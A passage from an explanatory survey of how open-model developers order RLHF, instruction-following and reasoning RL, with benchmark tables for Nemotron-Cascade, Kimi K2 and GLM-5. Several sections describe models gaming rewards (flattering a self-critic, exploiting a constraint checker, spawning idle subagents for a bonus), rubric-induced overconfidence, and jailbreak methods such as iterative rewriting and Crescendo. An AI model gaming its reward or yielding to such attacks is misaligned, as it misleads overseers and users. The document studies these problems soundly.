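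*Nemotron 3 Super* describes no separate length control for RLHF, although the method otherwise resembles Nano's. It also describes a low-effort mode, in which the reward during joint RL depended on both correctness and the number of tokens. NVIDIA applied this to only 1 to 2% of the prompts. As with Nano, the paper gives scores only for the finished model.

### Nemotron-Cascade: preferences first

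Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, put RLHF first and published scores after every stage. They started from Qwen's 8- and 14-billion-parameter base models and fine-tuned them largely on responses from DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated R1. They made three models. Two of them, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, always think, while the third, an 8-billion-parameter model they call the unified model, can also answer directly. Each model then went through five kinds of RL in turn, from most general to most specialised.

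The table follows the unified model. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix reported bugs in real software.

| Benchmark | SFT | RLHF | Instruction RL | Math RL | Code RL | Software RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 70.0 | 90.1 | 88.0 | 87.0 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| IFEval | 70.8 | 50.1 | 90.4 | 92.1 | 90.7 | 90.2 |
| IFBench | 21.2 | 24.5 | 40.5 | 40.4 | 38.1 | 40.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 83.6 | 86.1 | 86.2 | 90.2 | 89.1 | 89.5 |
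| AIME 2025 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 81.9 | 80.5 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 63.5 | 66.8 | 66.1 | 65.7 | 67.4 | 66.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 56.7 | 67.2 | 66.7 | 67.4 | 71.5 | 71.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 26.1 | 28.2 | 28.3 | 30.6 | 31.6 | 37.2 |

Each checkpoint was trained from the one to its left, so the difference between their scores estimates the effect of the added stage. The IFEval scores are from non-thinking mode and the rest are from thinking mode.

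The most surprising gain is on LiveCodeBench, where RLHF accounted for 10.5 of the 14.4 points gained over the whole pipeline, even though it included no programming contests or mathematics. Code RL added about 4 points. RLHF also accounted for 9.2 of the 11.5 points gained by the 14-billion-parameter model. In R1's long preference run, by contrast, performance on Codeforces problems fell.

This wasn't because NVIDIA used less preference training. Its RLHF ran for about 800 steps of 128 requests each. If DeepSeek kept its usual batch size in R1's last 400 steps, NVIDIA's models went through about eight times as many requests as R1 did in those steps, counting repeats.

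The reward model may be part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues built it from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained it on 82,000 preference pairs, more than half of which came from people. For the rest, they had a stronger model answer a slightly off-topic version of the request and paired the result with a weaker model's answer to the actual request. These pairs trained the reward model to prefer a plainer answer that addresses the request over a polished one that doesn't.

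They also removed mathematics and competitive programming from the RLHF prompts, because a program can judge those more reliably. In an early run that included mathematics, the AIME 2025 score fell by 2%.

### Why RLHF might improve reasoning

Wang and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to shorter, less repetitive reasoning. After SFT, the small models tended to ramble, and 15 to 20% of their AIME attempts were still unfinished at 32,000 tokens. An unfinished attempt scores zero even if the reasoning up to that point is sound.

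RLHF discouraged long responses by limiting them to 12,000 tokens. If the model hadn't finished thinking by then, the reward model usually gave the incomplete text a low score. After RLHF, the unified model used far fewer reasoning tokens on LiveCodeBench and solved more problems at every difficulty level. Math RL and code RL later made its reasoning longer again, with further gains on medium and hard problems.

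A model that wastes fewer tokens is also a better starting point for reasoning RL. Wang and colleagues say that math RL needed significantly fewer steps after RLHF. The only experiment that directly addresses the question of order is an early study in which they ran math and code RL first, then RLHF and instruction following. They dropped that order and give no scores for it.

The scores can't show how much of the reasoning gain comes from learning preferences and how much from finishing sooner. If finishing sooner accounts for most of it, a simple reward for brevity might improve reasoning as much, without a reward model. RLHF would then help reasoning mostly in models that learned to write unnecessarily long responses during SFT, such as small models trained on a much larger model's long traces.

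In another experiment in the paper, Wang and colleagues applied RLHF to AceReason-Nemotron-1.0-7B, which had already been through math and code RL, using reward models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters. The smallest reward model led to longer answers, while the largest kept lengths stable and led to an AIME 2025 score about 3 points higher. Both explanations fit this result. It also suggests that a poor reward model is riskier when preference training comes late, since no later reasoning stage can correct the problems it causes. But the experiment varied the reward model and not the order, so it can't show that RLHF would have helped more at the start.

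### The conflict with strict instructions

RLHF lowered the unified model's IFEval score by almost 21 points and the thinking-only models' scores by 21 and 14 points. These are by far the largest drops in the pipeline.

Wang and colleagues attribute the drop in IFEval scores to overlap between the requests in RLHF and those in the benchmark, and to a reward model that favors qualities in conflict with strict constraints. For example, a reader may well prefer a full, helpful 340-word summary to a thin 290-word one, even if the request set a 300-word limit. Scores on IFBench, which tests less familiar kinds of constraint, rose slightly for all three models during the same stage. That makes a general loss of instruction following less likely, although the IFBench scores started so low that they had little room to fall.

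Instruction-following RL then caused the opposite problem. In early experiments, it lowered the preference scores that RLHF had just raised. Its reward came from a program that checked only the constraints, so a badly written summary got full marks if it was under 300 words.

Wang and colleagues solved the problem for the unified model by running instruction-following RL only in non-thinking mode, where they suspect the model is less prone to exploit the checking program. The skill carried over to thinking mode, where the model reached 85.3 on IFEval.

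The thinking-only models had no second mode to use, so Wang and colleagues combined the two rewards:

reward = 1 + sigmoid(z) if the response meets every constraint, and 0 otherwise

Here z is the reward model's score, measured in standard deviations from the group average, and the sigmoid function maps it to a value between 0 and 1. A response that meets the constraints gets 1.5 if its quality is average, 1.73 if it is one standard deviation better, and 1.27 if it is one standard deviation worse. A response that breaks the word limit gets 0 even if it is otherwise excellent, so quality only affects the reward for responses that follow the instructions.

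With both methods, IFEval scores rose by 25 to 40 points and finished well above their level after SFT, but Arena-Hard scores fell by 2 to 4 points. Some of the IFEval gain reflects practice, because much of the training data used IFEval's own categories of instruction. Scores on IFBench, a harder test of whether the skill generalises, rose by 15 to 18 points.

### What happened to the preference gains

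If reasoning RL wipes out preference training, putting preferences first is pointless. The Arena-Hard scores for all three models show how much survived.

| After | 8B, thinking only | 8B, unified | 14B, thinking only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 71.7 | 70.0 | 76.9 |
| RLHF | 89.9 | 90.1 | 93.1 |
| Instruction RL | 86.3 | 88.0 | 90.2 |
| Math RL | 84.0 | 87.0 | 89.3 |
| Code RL | 85.4 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
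| Software RL | 85.8 | 87.9 | 89.5 |

The finished models kept between 77% and 89% of what RLHF had added. Most of the loss came from instruction-following RL. Math RL removed another 1 to 2 points, and code and software RL changed little. A small loss is probably real because scores fell in all three models after both instruction RL and math RL, although a single 1-point drop could be noise.

The preference gains also don't seem to come mainly from style. In a test of RLHF settings, the unified model scored 91.0 in the ordinary ranking and 89.4 in one that adjusts for features such as length and formatting.

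Wang and colleagues give several reasons why RL should preserve earlier skills better than SFT. The model trains on its own outputs, so behaviour that still earns a reward keeps appearing. The reward also favours good results without requiring particular wording, and shorter, more accurate answers help in almost every domain. They expect forgetting where two rewards conflict on similar requests, and this happened between RLHF and IFEval.

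The Cascade account is hard to reconcile with the Nano and Super reports, in which training on one kind of task at a time did serious damage. The difference could come from the order of the tasks or from their number, since Cascade had five RL stages and Super had 21 kinds of task. Cascade's successor moved partway towards the approach in Nano and Super.

### Nemotron-Cascade 2: preferences in the middle

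In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the same base model as Nemotron 3 Nano. They moved instruction-following RL to the start, then ran joint RL on science questions, tool use and structured output, followed by on-policy distillation, RLHF, and finally RL on long documents, programming and software engineering. RLHF therefore still comes before the heaviest training on code.

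Yang and colleagues give two reasons for putting instruction-following training first. It can lower preference scores, but RLHF can repair them afterwards, and their version of RLHF hardly affects instruction following. Training it early also produces a model that follows instructions very well and can serve as a teacher in the distillation.

In the first Cascade, Wang and colleagues tried swapping RLHF and instruction following in the unified model and got much worse results. By the second, the reward model was generative, a change they had suggested might ease the conflict. RLHF also ran for about 30 steps instead of 800, and a KL penalty held the model closer to its starting point. The new order worked for instruction following. The IFBench score was 83.1 after the first stage and 82.9 in the finished model, although the distillation in between may have helped to preserve it.

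The conflict remained, however. Running RLHF in both thinking and non-thinking modes had given the best results in the first Cascade, but when Yang and colleagues tried it this time, instruction following fell too far for them to recover it, so they used thinking mode alone. They conclude that no single order of stages is best for every model, and that developers should look for the order in which the stages interfere least with one another.

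The distillation stage makes the order of the stages matter less. The student learned from three teachers from the same pipeline: the SFT checkpoint for mathematics, an RLHF-trained copy of it for preferences, and a checkpoint from the earlier RL stages for the rest. In a test with mathematics alone, distillation raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9 to 92.0, matching the teacher. Since that teacher was the SFT checkpoint, the RL before distillation had apparently lowered the score by about 2 points.

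Distillation was also faster than RLHF at teaching preferences. On Arena-Hard v2's creative writing requests, 52 steps of distillation raised the score from 40.6 to 71.0, while RLHF took 160 steps to reach 71.2. That comparison leaves out the RLHF needed to train the teacher.

Nano and Cascade 2 share a base model and used the same preference data for RLHF, but comparing their scores doesn't settle whether RLHF belongs first or last. Cascade 2 leads by 83.5 to 67.7 on Arena-Hard v2, 82.9 to 71.5 on IFBench and 87.2 to 68.3 on LiveCodeBench v6. It also had different SFT data, used distillation and trained on code in a separate stage, any of which could account for much of the lead. The comparison would be inconclusive even if everything else were equal, because both pipelines ran RLHF between other RL stages.

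### The case for each order

The Allen Institute for AI also puts preference training before RL. It trains its Olmo 3 models with SFT, then direct preference optimization (DPO), then RL with verifiable rewards, the same order as Tülu 3.

| Model | Training after SFT, in order |
|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron | Reasoning RL, instruction following, preferences |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Joint RL, RLHF, joint RL again |
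| Nemotron 3 Super | Joint RL including preferences, software RL, RLHF |
| Nemotron-Cascade | RLHF, instruction RL, math RL, code RL, software RL |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Instruction RL, joint RL, distillation, RLHF, long-document RL, code RL, software RL |
| Olmo 3 | DPO, RL with verifiable rewards |

The argument for putting preference training last is that users get the final checkpoint, and other training is least likely to undo the effects of the last stage. The Cascade results support this, since later stages did lower Arena-Hard scores. A reward model used late also scores responses much like those the finished model will write, and can correct faults introduced by reasoning RL. R1 and Qwen3 both improved a great deal with general training at the end and lost little or no reasoning ability. The main risk is reward hacking, which DeepSeek limited by stopping early.

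Still, ending with RLHF doesn't guarantee high preference scores. Super scored 73.9 on the hard prompts in Arena-Hard v2, barely above Nano's 72.1 and well below Cascade 2's 88.2, although Super is by far the largest of the three.

The argument for an early preference stage is that it gives reasoning RL a better starting model, and that any harm to mathematics or code can be repaired later by rewards that are harder to exploit than a reward model. In Cascade, which used this order, Arena-Hard scores fell 2 to 4 points after their peak, while the preference stage itself raised LiveCodeBench scores by about 10 points. This evidence is the stronger of the two because it comes from measurements after every stage, but it covers only models with 8 and 14 billion parameters whose reasoning was initially too long. A model that already reasons concisely might gain much less.

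To decide between the orders, researchers would need to start several runs from one SFT checkpoint, with the same requests, reward models and total computing time:

1. RLHF, then reasoning RL.
2. Reasoning RL, then RLHF.
3. A short stage that rewards only brevity, then reasoning RL, then RLHF.
4. Both kinds of training mixed throughout.

Researchers comparing the two orders should match computing time rather than the number of steps, because a model that writes shorter answers completes more steps per hour. They should tune the settings for each order with equal effort, since the two Cascade projects needed quite different kinds of RLHF. They should also repeat each run with several random seeds and collect human votes on the results.

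The researchers should test every checkpoint with a tight and a generous token limit. If the first run reasons better than the second only under the tight limit, RLHF has mostly taught the model to finish in time. If the third run then reasons as well as the first and people prefer its answers, developers should teach brevity early and leave preference training until the end. If the first run keeps its lead under the generous limit, that would be good evidence that early preference training improves the reasoning itself. NVIDIA has released the models and training data for the first Cascade, so a well-equipped outside group could run this test with an 8-billion-parameter model.

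## Kimi K2, K2.5 and K3: rewards for open-ended answers

NVIDIA tried preference training early, late and in the middle. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, mostly avoided having to choose an order with Kimi K2 in July 2025. After SFT, K2 went through one joint RL stage that covered mathematics, code, instruction following, safety, creative writing and everyday questions, with no separate stage for helpfulness and style.

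K2 has about a trillion parameters, uses 32 billion of them for each token, and answers without a long reasoning trace. Moonshot therefore had no reasoning model to repair, whereas DeepSeek did after R1-Zero. It trained K2 on checkable problems and open-ended requests at the same time, which should make training on the checkable problems less likely to erode the qualities rewarded in open-ended answers. Nemotron 3 Super's joint stage also included a preference reward, but that reward came from a separate model, while K2 grades its own answers.

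### The tasks in the joint stage

*Kimi K2* (2025) lists five groups of tasks under verifiable rewards:

- **Mathematics, science and logic:** problems with known answers, which the SFT model found neither too easy nor too hard.
- **Programming:** contest problems and real GitHub issues, both with tests.
- **Instruction following:** a program checks requirements such as length, and a judge model checks those that need interpretation. A further check catches responses that claim to have followed an instruction but haven't.
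- **Faithfulness:** a judge model looks for sentences that state a fact without support in the context.
- **Safety:** one model keeps rewriting harmful requests to get an unsafe response from a target model, and a judge model decides whether it succeeded.

"Verifiable" is a loose word for the last three, since a judge model supplies some or all of the verdicts.

Creative writing and open-ended questions have no such check. Moonshot's Kimi website gives writing a research report as an example of a task developers usually consider non-verifiable. For these tasks, Moonshot uses what it calls a self-critique rubric reward.

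### How K2 judges its own answers

1. During SFT, Moonshot trained K2 on public and in-house preference data, so that it could already compare answers competently when RL began.
2. In RL, K2 writes several answers to a general request. In this role Moonshot calls it the actor.
3. K2 also acts as the critic, which compares the answers in pairs against written rubrics and ranks them.
4. Training makes the answers that rank highly more likely.
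5. Throughout RL, Moonshot keeps updating the critic, using the actor's attempts at tasks with verifiable rewards.

The rubrics are of three kinds.

| Kind | Rubric | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Clarity and relevance | A concise answer to the actual question, without long lists, and a single clear choice when the user wants one |
| Core | Conversational fluency and engagement | A natural exchange, with useful observations, a suitable tone and a sparing use of follow-up questions |
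| Core | Objective and grounded interaction | No flattery, and no commentary on the question or the conversation |
| Prescriptive | Initial praise | No compliment to the user or the question at the start |
| Prescriptive | Explicit justification | No sentence explaining why the response is good or how it met the request |
| Human-written | Varies | Criteria that Moonshot's data team wrote for particular kinds of request |

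The core rubrics describe the assistant Moonshot wants, and the prescriptive rubrics are meant to prevent reward hacking. An actor that opens with "Good question!" might get a higher score from the critic without improving its answer. A closing sentence about how fully the response has covered the topic is worse, because it is effectively an argument to the critic for a higher score.

Moonshot can make a rubric mandatory, but otherwise the critic has some freedom to weigh the rubrics against its own prior preferences. A checklist would be more predictable but would handle unusual requests badly, such as a request for a long list.

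### Working through one request

Suppose a user asks, "Should I tell my manager that I'm looking for another job?", and the actor writes four answers:

- **A** begins "Great question!" and then briefly advises waiting for a signed offer.
- **B** gives the same advice in two short paragraphs, with a reason.
- **C** lists eleven considerations and recommends nothing.
- **D** also advises waiting, but adds that this might be wrong, because much depends on the manager.

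Suppose also that the data team's rubric for career questions asks for a practical next step. Comparing the four answers in pairs gives six comparisons. C loses all three of its comparisons because it offers neither a clear choice nor a next step. A loses to B and D because of its compliment. B beats D because D hedges.

*Kimi K2* doesn't explain how a ranking becomes a number. One simple way is to use the share of comparisons that each answer won.

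| Answer | Wins | Reward | Reward minus the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | +0.50 |
| D | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | +0.17 |
| A | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| C | 0 of 3 | 0.00 | −0.50 |

Moonshot's algorithm then reduces the following loss, averaged over the answers:

loss = (reward − mean reward − τ × log(new probability / old probability))²

The probabilities are those of the whole answer under the new and old versions of the model, and τ limits how far training moves the model. The loss for an answer is zero when its log ratio equals its advantage divided by τ. If τ were 1, training would push B's probability towards about 1.65 (e^0.5) times its old value, and C's towards about 0.61 times. A larger τ makes both changes smaller.

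Unlike GRPO, K2's loss doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, but a ranking can still make a trivial gap count as much as a large one. If the actor later writes four answers that are all similar to B, some will still win more comparisons than others, and the best one can get +0.50 again for a difference that no user would notice.

### What keeps the critic grounded

A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy (the model in training) produces answers less like those in the reward model's training data. Moonshot instead updates its critic along with the policy. To keep the two from going wrong together, it trains the critic on results that don't depend on the critic's own scores.

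In the earlier example of adding the primes below 20, if one attempt reaches 77 and another 75, a program can verify that 77 is right. Moonshot can use that result to correct a critic that ranked 75 higher. In *Kimi K2*, Moonshot argues that this also improves the critic's more subjective judgments, so that progress on checkable tasks carries over to tasks a program can't check.

That seems plausible for some aspects of answer quality. A critic that has become better at spotting a faulty derivation may also notice a bad argument in an essay. But mathematics problems don't show whether a wedding toast is too sentimental. For such matters of taste, the critic depends on its initial preference data and the rubrics, and perhaps on the model-judged tasks that Moonshot also counts as verifiable. *Kimi K2* doesn't compare an updated critic with a frozen one, so how much the grounding helps is unknown.

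### Length limits and protection against forgetting

Moonshot set a token limit on responses for each type of task to keep them from growing during RL, as Nemotron 3 Nano's did. It cut off and penalized responses that exceeded the limit. Moonshot reports that this made K2 significantly more token-efficient but doesn't give response lengths with and without the limit. The finished model could still write too much on hard reasoning tasks or when a tool was unclearly defined, sometimes so much that its output was cut off.

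Joint RL can also make a model forget things that none of the RL tasks exercise. Moonshot chose a set of high-quality examples by hand and added an extra term, the PTX loss, to the RL objective:

total loss = RL loss + weight × PTX loss

The PTX loss is an ordinary SFT loss. It rises when the model gives the chosen examples a lower probability, so it penalizes an update that improves code but makes the model less likely to write a good letter. OpenAI had used a similar term for InstructGPT, with pretraining text in place of chosen examples. Moonshot says the term substantially improves generalization, but again gives no figure.

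Moonshot also lowered the sampling temperature over the training run. K2's answers were varied early on, which helps the model find good approaches in creative writing and hard reasoning. They became more consistent as the temperature fell.

### What K2's results can show

*Kimi K2* reports scores for the base model and the finished model but not for the stages between them, so it has no comparison like the one between Dev3 and R1. The LiveCodeBench score rose from 26.3 to 53.7, although the two tests used different settings, and nobody outside Moonshot can tell how much of that gain came from SFT and how much from RL. The paper reports no preference scores for the base model.

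The finished model's scores show a suggestive pattern. Arena-Hard v2 has separate win rates for hard prompts and creative writing, and Moonshot tested every model without extended thinking.

| Model | Hard prompts | Creative writing | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 54.5 | 85.0 | 89.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.9 | 59.3 | 81.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 39.9 | 59.8 | 83.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 59.7 | 68.5 | 87.4 |
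| GPT-4.1 | 51.7 | 61.5 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.7 | 72.8 | 84.3 |

K2 trails Claude Opus 4 on hard prompts but leads every other model on creative writing by at least 12 points. This is roughly what we would expect if the self-critique reward worked, since no program can score creative writing for a model to learn from. But good writing in the SFT data, or a judge model whose preferences resemble Moonshot's rubrics, could produce the same pattern.

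Moonshot also built a Chinese test from real user requests and kept its questions private. K2 won 65.4% of comparisons with ChatGPT-4o and lost 17.0%, and its results against Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3-0324 were similar. *Kimi K2* doesn't say whether people or models chose the winners.

The best evidence from outside the company is the voting on LMSYS Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). On July 17, 2025, K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models, with more than 3,000 votes. That many votes give a win rate accurate to within about two percentage points, which is enough to place K2 near the top but not to confirm that it was exactly fifth. The voters knew nothing of Moonshot's critic, but their questions ranged from code to poetry, so the ranking doesn't measure K2's prose alone.

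*How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) argues that K2 shows rough categories, thoughtfully applied, can make useful rewards for qualitative work. K2's results are consistent with this, but testing it would require training a second K2 without the rubrics.

### Overconfidence and the model's own tastes

In the worked example, B and D gave the same advice, and D lost because it included a true caveat. Moonshot acknowledges that the rubrics may favor answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous or subjective, and that K2 "may occasionally overstate certainty" as a result.

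Moonshot gives two causes. The core rubric on clarity rewards a single decisive answer, and Moonshot says the prescriptive rules prohibit disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong". But the two published rules don't mention hedging. Either Moonshot hasn't published its full instructions, or the critic applies the ban on self-justification to any remark an answer makes about itself.

None of the published scores measure this overconfidence. K2 did well on factuality tests that supply a document, including an 88.5 on FACTS Grounding, which is consistent with the reward for faithfulness to the context. But a model can report a document accurately and still be overconfident about, say, somebody's manager. K2 also answered 31.0% of SimpleQA's short factual questions correctly, more than the other open models Moonshot tested, but a confident mistake and an "I don't know" count the same in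 that score. Separate figures for wrong answers and abstentions, from before and after RL, would be much more informative.

Overconfidence is one example of a general weakness in self-grading. K2's critic and actor have the same knowledge and much the same habits. If the actor has learned a false claim about employment law, the critic has probably learned it too and won't mark the answer down. If the critic scores a certain kind of opening sentence slightly higher, the actor learns to write it more often, and nothing in Moonshot's updates from mathematics and code would correct this. A separate reward model, like the ones DeepSeek and Qwen trained, also makes errors, but they need not match the policy's.

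Preference data gave the critic its first standards, people wrote the rubrics, and a separate judge checks claims against the context. These safeguards make a runaway preference less likely, but they also mean that much of K2's standard for good writing, including its preference for decisiveness, came from Moonshot.

Self-grading is also practical, because Moonshot doesn't have to train and store another very large model or build a new reward model whenever the policy improves. To test whether the critic is drifting toward K2's own habits and away from what people prefer, Moonshot could train two copies of K2 with the same rubrics, one with the self-updating critic and one with an independent judge, and ask people to compare their answers at several points in training. If the critic's scores for the first copy kept rising while the human ratings levelled off, the critic would be rewarding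 qualities that people don't value.

### K2's safety results

Moonshot tested safety with Promptfoo, a tool that generates hostile requests, and had people review the results. An iterative jailbreak repeatedly rewrites a request to find a version that works. Crescendo starts an innocent conversation and escalates it. The table shows selected pass rates, in percent.

| Type of request | Attack | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B-A22B |
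|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | None | 98.0 | 90.5 | 99.0 | 98.5 |
| Harmful | Iterative jailbreak | 92.2 | 66.7 | 72.6 | 74.5 |
| Harmful | Crescendo | 64.7 | 64.7 | 80.4 | 86.3 |
| Criminal | None | 100 | 99.6 | 95.5 | 99.2 |
| Criminal | Iterative jailbreak | 57.6 | 21.2 | 25.8 | 53.0 |
| Criminal | Crescendo | 56.1 | 31.8 | 42.4 | 59.1 |
| Security | Iterative jailbreak | 43.9 | 61.0 | 43.9 | 78.0 |

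K2 does especially well against iterative jailbreaks on harmful and criminal requests, possibly because its safety training used attacks of that type, although Moonshot says it did not optimize specifically for the test. On security requests, which include attempts to extract hidden instructions or obtain malicious code, K2 ties for last under the same attack. The Crescendo attack often succeeds in both categories shown.

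Moonshot used only three prompts per language for each combination of risk and attack, so differences of a few points mean little. It published no safety scores from before RL. The test also doesn't include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so it can't measure over-refusal.

### K2.5: judging more than conversation

Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, handles images and video and can answer with or without extended thinking. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes SFT on responses from K2, from Kimi K2 Thinking (a reasoning version of K2) and from in-house specialist models. K2.5 therefore learned some of its reasoning skill from other models' responses before its own RL began, much as Dev3 had learned from Dev2's. Moonshot then trained K2.5 with RL on visual tasks, and after that with joint RL on text and images. It organized the joint RL by ability, such as knowledge, reasoning,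 coding and agentic work, and still had no separate stage for the quality of open-ended answers.

The main change in reward design from K2 to K2.5 is that Moonshot uses model-based grading for more kinds of tasks. K2's critic graded responses to open-ended requests. In K2.5, generative reward models also grade coding agents, search agents and agents that produce things like web pages, in addition to any verifiable reward. If two programs pass every test and draw the requested chart, but one chart has overlapping labels, a reward model can score the clearer chart higher even though the test results are the same. The grading criteria include helpfulness, relevance, a suitable level of detail, strict instruction following and the look of the result.

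This lets the model keep learning after it has got everything right, which also gives it more opportunity to exploit the judge. To guard against this, Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task, so a trick that scores well under one rubric should score lower under another. Moonshot introduces these reward models without a score to show what they added or how well the precaution works.

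Moonshot phased out another imperfect reward. K2.5 can divide a job among several copies of itself, called subagents, and during training it received a bonus for starting them. A model could collect that bonus by starting many subagents with nothing useful to do, so Moonshot added a reward for finished subtasks, then reduced both bonuses to zero over the course of training. It could remove them because the reward for the overall result remained. For a request such as a wedding toast, the critic's judgment is the only source of reward, so Moonshot can't phase it out.

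K2.5 also has a better method of controlling length. Moonshot had found that a model trained under a rigid limit learns to cut its reasoning short and then can't make use of a larger allowance. Its new method, Toggle, alternates between two phases:

- In the limited phase, a correct answer earns its reward only if it fits the problem's token budget. The budget doesn't apply to problems that the model still fails too often.
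- In the free phase, any correct answer earns its reward, up to the overall maximum length.

Each problem's budget comes from the lengths of the model's correct answers at the start of training. If these were 4,000, 6,000, 9,000 and 15,000 tokens and Moonshot used the median, the budget would be 7,500. Once the model solves the problem reliably, a correct answer of 12,000 tokens would get no reward in the limited phase and full reward in the free phase.

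When Moonshot tried Toggle on K2 Thinking, output length fell by 25 to 30% on average with a negligible effect on scores. Training on mathematics and programming alone also shortened answers to general knowledge and science questions, with a marginal loss of accuracy. K2.5 beats K2 Thinking on all seven reasoning tests in Moonshot's comparison and uses fewer tokens on six of them. These results are good evidence about reasoning length, but they don't cover letters, stories or advice.

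*Kimi K2.5* reports scores from before and after one stage, the RL on visual tasks. MMLU-Pro rose from 84.7 to 86.4, GPQA Diamond from 84.3 to 86.4, and LongBench v2, a test of long documents, from 56.7 to 58.9. So visual training didn't harm the model's knowledge or reasoning in text, and probably helped a little, though the GPQA gain is only about four of 198 questions. None of the three tests measures style or helpfulness.

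The final K2.5 model scored 75.6 on AdvancedIF, a test of following complex instructions, compared with 58.8 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 81.1 for GPT-5.2. Moonshot's main table of results has no Arena-Hard score, writing test or safety test, so it doesn't show whether K2.5 writes better or resists jailbreaks better than K2.

### K3: a general specialist

For Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from July 2026, Moonshot stopped using the single joint run. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes RL in general, agentic and coding domains, at several levels of reasoning effort. According to third-party research notes, the order was SFT, then RL for nine specialists, then on-policy distillation from all nine into one model. The notes label the specialists by domain and effort level, so each of the three domains probably has three specialists, one per effort level.

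General training is therefore separate again, but it runs in parallel with the coding and agentic training. The abstract of *Kimi K3* gives no scores for the general specialists and doesn't describe the rewards for open-ended answers or the safety training.

K2's critic learned from checkable problems because they were part of the same run as the open-ended requests. If, after the split, a general specialist trains apart from code and also grades its own answers, Moonshot has to either put enough checkable problems into the general domain or update the critic with results from the other specialists to keep its judgments grounded in checkable results.

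## GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2: keeping reasoning skill during general training

Training a model on a new objective can undo what it learned from an earlier one. Researchers call this forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when the loss is severe. It is a particular risk when developers add general training after reasoning RL. Qwen3-32B's 2.4-point fall on AIME may be a mild case.

Zhipu AI trained GLM-5 (February 2026) in separate stages of reasoning RL, agentic RL and general RL, then used earlier checkpoints as teachers to restore lost skills. DeepSeek instead combined all three kinds of RL in one stage for DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025), so no objective was trained after another.

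### How a later stage undoes an earlier one

Suppose a model gives long answers at the same rate, whatever the request. Long answers solve 80% of mathematics problems and short ones solve 50%. For requests to write a letter, a judge model scores short answers 0.9 on average and long ones 0.6.

After RL on mathematics, the model gives long answers 90% of the time and solves 77% of the problems. RL on letters alone then reduces long answers to 20%, and accuracy in mathematics falls to 56%. The second stage never penalizes a correct solution, but it contains no mathematics problems, so its reward does nothing to prevent either drop.

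Mixing mathematics and letter-writing requests changes which behavior earns the most reward. With equal numbers of each, a model that always writes at length averages 0.70, as does one that always writes briefly. A model that writes at length for mathematics and briefly for letters averages 0.85. Real models already distinguish the two kinds of request to some extent, so they usually lose much less than the 21 points in this example.

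The model in the example can still solve problems when it writes at length. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) cites work showing that some measured forgetting is similarly recoverable and leaves the underlying knowledge intact. This matters for GLM-5's remedy because restoring a habit should be easier than reteaching a lost skill.

Forgetting is often partial. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trained models for harmlessness and helpfulness with DPO, in both orders. After harmlessness training, the model ranked the more harmless response higher in 67.0% of pairs, where 50% is neutral. Subsequent helpfulness training lowered this to 61.4% and reduced the margin by which the model favored harmless responses by 24%. In the opposite order, harmlessness training reduced the margin for helpful responses by 69%. *ACLArena* (2026), a study of agents trained in several stages,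 suggests that such losses are uneven because different tasks change the model's weights in directions that only partly agree.

RL with verifiable rewards may harm a model's existing skills less than other training does. Lambert, in *Q&A 3*, recalls that Tülu 3 could learn mathematics this way without getting worse at unrelated tasks. But general RL also relies on reward models, and the style it rewards can conflict directly with long reasoning.

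### GLM-5's general RL

*GLM-5* (2026) describes a model with 744 billion parameters that uses 40 billion for each token. Zhipu runs the RL stages in sequence but mixes related tasks within them. Reasoning RL covers mathematics, science, code and problems that require tools, in roughly equal amounts, and Zhipu reports steady gains in all four. Agentic RL then covers software engineering, terminal work and web search.

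General RL comes next and has three aims:

- **Foundational correctness:** fewer factual errors, inconsistencies, language mistakes and failures to follow instructions. Zhipu treats this as a precondition for the other aims, since a polished answer can still mislead.
- **Emotional intelligence:** empathetic, insightful responses in a natural style.
- **Task-specific quality:** better results in particular kinds of work, such as writing, translation, role-play and question answering.

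Harmlessness isn't among the stated aims. Zhipu combines three sources of reward because each has a different weakness.

| Source of reward | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Precise and easy to interpret | Cover only what a program can check |
| Outcome reward models, which score a finished response | Consistent and efficient | Easier for the model to exploit |
| Generative reward models | Harder to exploit | Scores vary more |

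The combination makes sense for a request like a 200-word apology, because a rule can count the words while the reward models score how sincere the apology sounds. But Zhipu doesn't explain how it weights the three sources or what happens when their scores conflict.

Zhipu also uses responses written by human experts as examples of style and quality. It had observed that training only on model-generated responses tends to produce recognizable machine prose, often wordy and formulaic. Zhipu's experts wrote answers, whereas for Kimi K2 people wrote some of the criteria for judging answers. *GLM-5* doesn't specify whether the model is trained to imitate the expert answers directly or a judge uses them for comparison, and it doesn't report testing a model trained without them.

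### Earlier checkpoints as teachers

Zhipu's main protection against forgetting is on-policy cross-stage distillation. The final checkpoints of earlier stages become teachers, and each supplies requests from its own RL training set. Each token in the student's answer then receives an advantage:

advantage = log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

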